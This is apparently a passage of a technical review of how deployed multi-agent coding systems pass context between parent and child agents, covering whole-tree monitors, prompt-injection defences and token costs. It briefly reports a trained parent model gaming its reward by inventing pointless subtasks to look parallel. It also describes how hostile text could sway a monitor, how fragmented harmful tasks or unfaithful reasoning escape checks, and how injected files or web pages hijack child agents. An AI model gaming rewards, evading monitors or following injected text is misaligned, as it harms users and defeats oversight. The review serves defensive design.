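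Prohibitions are also easy to lose when one model summarises for another. The UT Austin lecture lists source links, qualifiers and open questions as the first things to disappear, and recommends passing on the original file instead of a summary. Many prohibitions are qualifiers. For example, "Switch every timestamp to UTC, except in `billing/`" still makes sense as an instruction if the summary drops "except in `billing/`".

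The parent doesn't have to pass some rules to the child if software enforces them. If the system makes `billing/` read-only, the child's edit fails even if its context omits the restriction, which then appears in the error message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a basic form of this, in which the model commits to the tools it needs for a task and the software disables the rest. But software can't easily enforce a rule such as "don't promise anyone a refund". Even when software can enforce a rule, somebody has to turn the user's instruction into a permission before the child starts.

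A child that sees only a fragment of a task may also be unable to tell what the fragment is for, and so may help with something it would refuse if it could see the whole task.

### A monitor that reads the whole tree

One possible answer to both problems is an outside monitor that reads the whole call tree, including every brief, tool call and report, and stops the work if the pieces together amount to something harmful or forbidden. Each child would still see only its own part, which would keep the benefits of isolation, and the monitor would make the judgements that require seeing the whole.

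The AgentSys validator is a limited version of this idea. With isolation but no sanitizer, adding the validator reduced successful attacks from 2.2% to 1.5%, a modest gain against attacks from outside. The test didn't measure whether a monitor can recognise a harmful purpose spread across many harmless-looking steps, which is a harder judgement.

The reply assumes that the monitor can safely read the relevant text. Wen and colleagues keep all tool output away from their validator so that hostile text can't influence it. The validator can therefore see that a child is trying to send an email, but not that the instruction came from a web page. A monitor that also read the web page would have better evidence, but an attacker could then use the page's text to influence the monitor directly. The filter in filtered HCH has the same weakness.

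The amount of text can also be a problem for the monitor. A tree of 1,000 sub-calls that each read 5,000 tokens contains 5 million tokens, far more than most models can read at once, and context rot would affect the monitor long before that. If the monitor splits the tree among its own sub-calls, each sees only a fragment and may be no better able to judge the whole than the sub-calls it is checking. Summaries would shorten the record, but they tend to lose the exceptions and qualifications that matter most for monitoring.

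The timing of a check also matters. AgentSys runs its check before a child takes an action that could change something. A monitor that reads the tree afterwards can report that a child edited `billing/`, which helps with undoing the edit, but it can't unsend an email.

Finally, a monitor that reads text can judge only what is written down. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because it leaves important factors out of its reasoning. Separate contexts may help, because the model has to write more of its reasoning as questions and answers. But even with separate contexts, about two-thirds of the mistakes Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted did not change the final answer. Some of those mistakes may not have mattered to the answer, but in other cases the monitor would have been reading steps that the model had largely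 ignored.

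## What deployed systems pass to their sub-calls, and why

As of late 2026, three widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cognition's Devin and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code, normally start a sub-call without the parent's history. A fourth, OpenAI's Codex, normally copies the history. The four differ less in what they send back to the parent. The parent reads a final report, and the rest of the sub-call's work stays out of the parent's context unless the parent looks it up.

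| Product | What a child gets by default | Fork | Messages during the task | What the parent can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The brief, its own system prompt and usually the project's instruction files | Yes, and Claude can start one on its own | Both ways, if the child has the messaging tool | The final report and any messages |
| Codex | A copy of the parent's conversation, according to users and an add-on maker | Yes, with all, some or none of the parent's turns | Both ways | The final answer and any messages |
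| Devin | A specific prompt in a new session | None documented | The parent can send instructions, and wakes when a child needs input | The child's full record, on request |
| Kimi Code | The task description | None documented | None documented, but the parent can give an existing child more work | The final result |

### Copying the history

In OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers who build on its models, the parent sets a parameter called `fork_turns` to choose how much of its context to pass on. The guide's example uses "all", but the guide doesn't give a default. Two unofficial sources report that Codex copies the full history if the parent leaves the parameter out. They are Vaughan (2026), in *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2*, and the developers of Trellis, an add-on for coding agents.

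Accounts differ on what the copy contains. A user on OpenAI's forum had Codex examine its own source code and wrote, in the thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, that Codex filters out reasoning and tool-call records. But Trellis's developers found that a child could still see the parent's records of starting subagents. The user and the developers may have been looking at different versions.

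Trellis tells an agent to wait for any subagents it has started. A child that inherited the parent's records followed this rule and began waiting, with an eight-minute time limit, for a subagent that was actually itself. The child had mistaken the parent's situation for its own, even though the copied history was current. Trellis now instructs the parent to set `fork_turns` to "none" every time, but cannot enforce this.

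A Codex parent can also copy only its most recent turns. This uses fewer tokens than a full fork, but in a long session it would leave out a rule the user stated near the beginning.

Anthropic has also moved Claude Code towards forks, first letting Claude start them on its own in terminal sessions, then making this the default elsewhere. It recommends a fork when any other child would need too much background to be useful, or when the user wants to try several approaches from the same starting point. Other children still start with a fresh context.

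### Starting clean

Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a main session that divides a large job among "managed Devins", each of which gets "a clean slate", a narrow task and its own virtual machine. This seems to conflict with Cognition's 2025 advice to share full context. According to ZenML's summary of Cognition's 2026 practice, the company still recommends sharing as much context as possible and letting only one agent write code, while the others contribute ideas.

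Managed Devins often write code in parallel, so they depart from both principles. The jobs Cognition suggests for them help explain why this can work. They include testing every page of an application, with one child per page, and replacing an icon library throughout a codebase in independent batches. For the icon migration, the main session first writes a reusable instruction for each part, which settles some of the choices that the children might otherwise make differently, and later resolves any remaining conflicts.

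Kimi Code relies most heavily on the brief. Moonshot AI's *Agents and Sub-Agents* explains that a child sees only the task description its parent passes it, not the parent's conversation. Kimi Code's three built-in types of child can't start children of their own, so by default a brief passes down only one level.

Kimi Code can show the user this description and ask for approval before the child starts. In the shop example, the user could then notice that the brief doesn't mention `billing/`. But Moonshot writes that it allows the delegation tool by default, so that the main agent can delegate repeatedly without interrupting the user. Cognition's Devin also starts child sessions without asking, unless the user turns automatic approval off.

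Briefs are harder to inspect in OpenAI's version for developers. The application receives a record that a child has started, but the brief in it is encrypted, as are the messages between agents, so a developer can't check from this record whether the parent passed on a prohibition. OpenAI's newer service for running agents lets developers read each subagent's saved history, though the live event record may still omit messages between agents.

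### Messages during the task

Messages let a parent fix a bad brief after the child has started. A Claude Code parent can send a correction, which the child treats as part of its instructions. A Codex parent can send extra information, assign more work or interrupt the child. Devin's coordinator can sleep while its children work, and the software wakes it when one of them needs input.

This helps when either the parent or the child detects the problem. The parent can still send the rule about `billing/` ten minutes late, perhaps before the child reaches that module, but nothing prompts the child to request it.

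Claude Code also doesn't let messages from other agents count as the user's approval for an action or change a child's permissions. A corrupted parent or sibling can therefore misdirect a child, but it can't expand what the child is allowed to do.

### What a subagent keeps out of its parent's context

The four policies specify how much context a parent passes to a sub-call. Builders care at least as much about what the sub-call returns to the parent. A fork inherits its parent's full context, but its own searches, test logs and failed attempts stay in its own context, just as they do with a fresh child.

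Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that this is the main value of a subagent. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which the parent started four subagents to restructure part of a program. Three of them ran at the same time and took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so the parent had all three results after about 12 minutes instead of nearly 25.

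Then the parent suggested checking on the agents that were still running. Garg agreed, expecting a short summary. Instead, the tool returned the full transcript of one subagent, with tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output. A second check did the same. The transcripts stayed in the parent's context, adding to the input it processed at every later step.

Garg concludes that a parent should keep requirements, decisions and the reasons for them, and let its children handle disposable detail. The parent is the only agent that builds an understanding over the whole session, so clutter in its context affects every later decision. Garg thinks a larger context window wouldn't solve this, because it would only leave room for more clutter.

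Two subagents in the same session also worked on different files in the same part of the program, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions first. Garg proposes keeping together tasks that need the same understanding of the code, which is close to Anthropic's advice to divide work by context. Another problem was that one subagent ran a command that temporarily set aside uncommitted changes across the whole repository while others were editing it. Nothing broke, but separate contexts didn't protect the agents from interfering with each other's work, because they shared the files.

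The evidence comes from one incident. When Garg prompted the parent to assess its own delegation, its response was that the status checks had used more tokens than the duplicated learning, but Garg had no token counts for individual calls to confirm this. Garg calls the larger argument a belief, not a measurement. But the transcripts did enter the parent's context, so the incident shows that a product can start a child in isolation and still lose the benefit of isolation when the parent checks the child's status.

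If the user asks about progress before a background child has finished, Claude Code's parent now answers that the child is still running. Devin's coordinator can see more. It can list summaries of a child's events, search them by text or open one in detail. This is also fetching on demand, but the information goes from child to parent. The coordinator can find where a child got stuck without reading the whole record each time.

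### Performance, speed and the token bill

The other builders give similar reasons. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that test logs and exploration notes can bury the requirements and decisions a parent needs, and recommends that children return summaries. Cognition writes that when one agent handles too much in a single session, context accumulates and it does worse on every subtask. Moonshot says isolation keeps the parent's context small and prevents parallel children from interfering with each other.

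Parallel work is the second common reason. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the company's research product, Agent Swarm, can run up to 300 subagents at once, far more than a coding agent normally uses, and make more than 4,000 tool calls in one task. A parent couldn't read every child's work at that scale. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes each child as keeping its own notes and reporting only key conclusions. Moonshot reports that accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 15.9% with a single agent to 33.3% with the swarm. Like Anthropic's research result, this comparison combines the effect of separate contexts with the effect of searching more.

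Moonshot had to train the parent to divide work usefully. It found that a parent could avoid doing so by handing everything to one child or by inventing pointless subtasks to make the work look parallel. Its training therefore rewarded the quality of the final answer and the completion of subtasks as well as parallelism.

Builders accept much higher token use in exchange for these benefits. Anthropic reports that a team of agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, so a job that takes one agent 200,000 tokens would take a team between 600,000 and 2 million. The extra tokens go to giving each agent its own context, messages between agents and summaries at each handoff. Anthropic's 2025 report on its research system put token use at about 15 times that of a chat. eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, a guide for company founders, repeats the "15x" without that baseline, which makes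 it look like a second estimate of the ratio between a team and a single agent. The two figures don't conflict, because a chat may be a single reply, while an agent working alone already makes many calls.

The extra computation doesn't always make a system faster. Moonshot says its swarm runs 4.5 times faster than one agent working sequentially, but Anthropic says teams of agents often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. Anthropic describes thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel work.

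Running children on cheaper models reduces the bill. When the main Claude Code conversation uses Fable, the built-in search agent often runs on Opus, and users can choose the still cheaper Haiku for their own subagents. In Codex, Vaughan found that the delegation tool's description hid the option to choose a model, although the software supported it. Children, which also inherited the parent's history, therefore ran on its expensive model.

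The user who started the OpenAI forum thread compared two machines with the same setup. One had started 360 subagents from a long session and the other 352 from a new one. The first used 2.6 times as many tokens, or about 2.5 times as many per subagent. The machines' work may have differed in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide to how many more tokens subagents use when they receive a full copy of the parent's context. Another user responded with instructions telling Codex to use `fork_turns: "none"` unless a child needs more context.

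Anthropic, however, says that caching makes a fork cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the parent's context. Both can be right, because a fresh subagent that has to reread thirty files may cost more than a fork, while one that only runs the tests doesn't need the history.

### Safety measures that restrict actions

The competitiveness objection to low-bandwidth oversight was that isolated systems would fall too far behind for anyone to use them. These products show that companies will use isolation where it improves the work, even at several times the token cost. Where a clean start would hurt, they offer forks, messages or shared files. But paying more for better results is different from accepting worse results for security, as a company would if it kept hostile text away from its main agent even though the agent then finished fewer tasks.

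Anthropic treats a child's report as possibly hostile. Before the parent reads the report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the software's own messages and marks that text so the parent won't mistake it for a real message. It adds a warning if the report mentions settings that would bypass permission checks. It also puts the report under a header saying that instructions inside carry no authority from the user. However, the scan doesn't check whether the content is malicious, and it never removes anything. The parent still reads the child's free text in full, whereas the parent in AgentSys receives only a completed form.

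In some products, a child also has much the same tools and access as its parent. In OpenAI's developer guide, every agent in a tree has the same tools. In OpenAI's newer service, subagents inherit the main agent's connections to outside services, including the credentials. A child that follows instructions on a hostile web page could therefore use those credentials, even though the page never enters the parent's history.

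Companies keep some safety restrictions that make their agents less useful. OpenAI's Codex turns network access off by default, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to leak data but also stops other agents from looking up documentation online. For security, Claude Code ignores certain settings in subagents that come with plugins, even though a legitimate plugin might need them. Both measures limit what an agent can do or connect to, but not which parts of a conversation it can read.

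Developers can get closer to the research designs by using features that these companies built for other purposes. Claude Code lets a user connect an outside service, such as an email system, to only one subagent. Anthropic says the purpose is to keep the service's tool descriptions out of the main context. The same setting could confine customer email to a child that can't edit files or send anything, though the child's report would still come back as free text.

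Codex has an experimental feature that addresses this second part. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a parent can start one worker for each row of a spreadsheet and require every answer to have a fixed structure. If each field could hold only "true" or "false", this would resemble the map-reduce pattern for containing prompt injections. But OpenAI's example uses text fields, which can carry hostile text, as in AgentSys. OpenAI presents the feature as a way to process large batches, so heavy use of it wouldn't show that developers want isolation for safety. CaMeL is much stricter, and combining these features wouldn't reproduce its checks on where data may go.

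Context isolation also leaves children open to attack through their standing instructions, which they still read. In Kimi Code, a file in a newly downloaded repository can replace the default child's entire system prompt, and the child keeps all its tools unless the file lists specific ones. Moonshot advises users to check such files as carefully as they would scripts. Claude Code won't run some of the commands or load some of the connections defined in a project's subagent files until the user trusts the folder.

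Builders also have a practical reason to restrict an agent's actions before they restrict its context. The agent gets an error it can report when a network request is blocked, but not when its context is missing a rule, such as the one about `billing/`.
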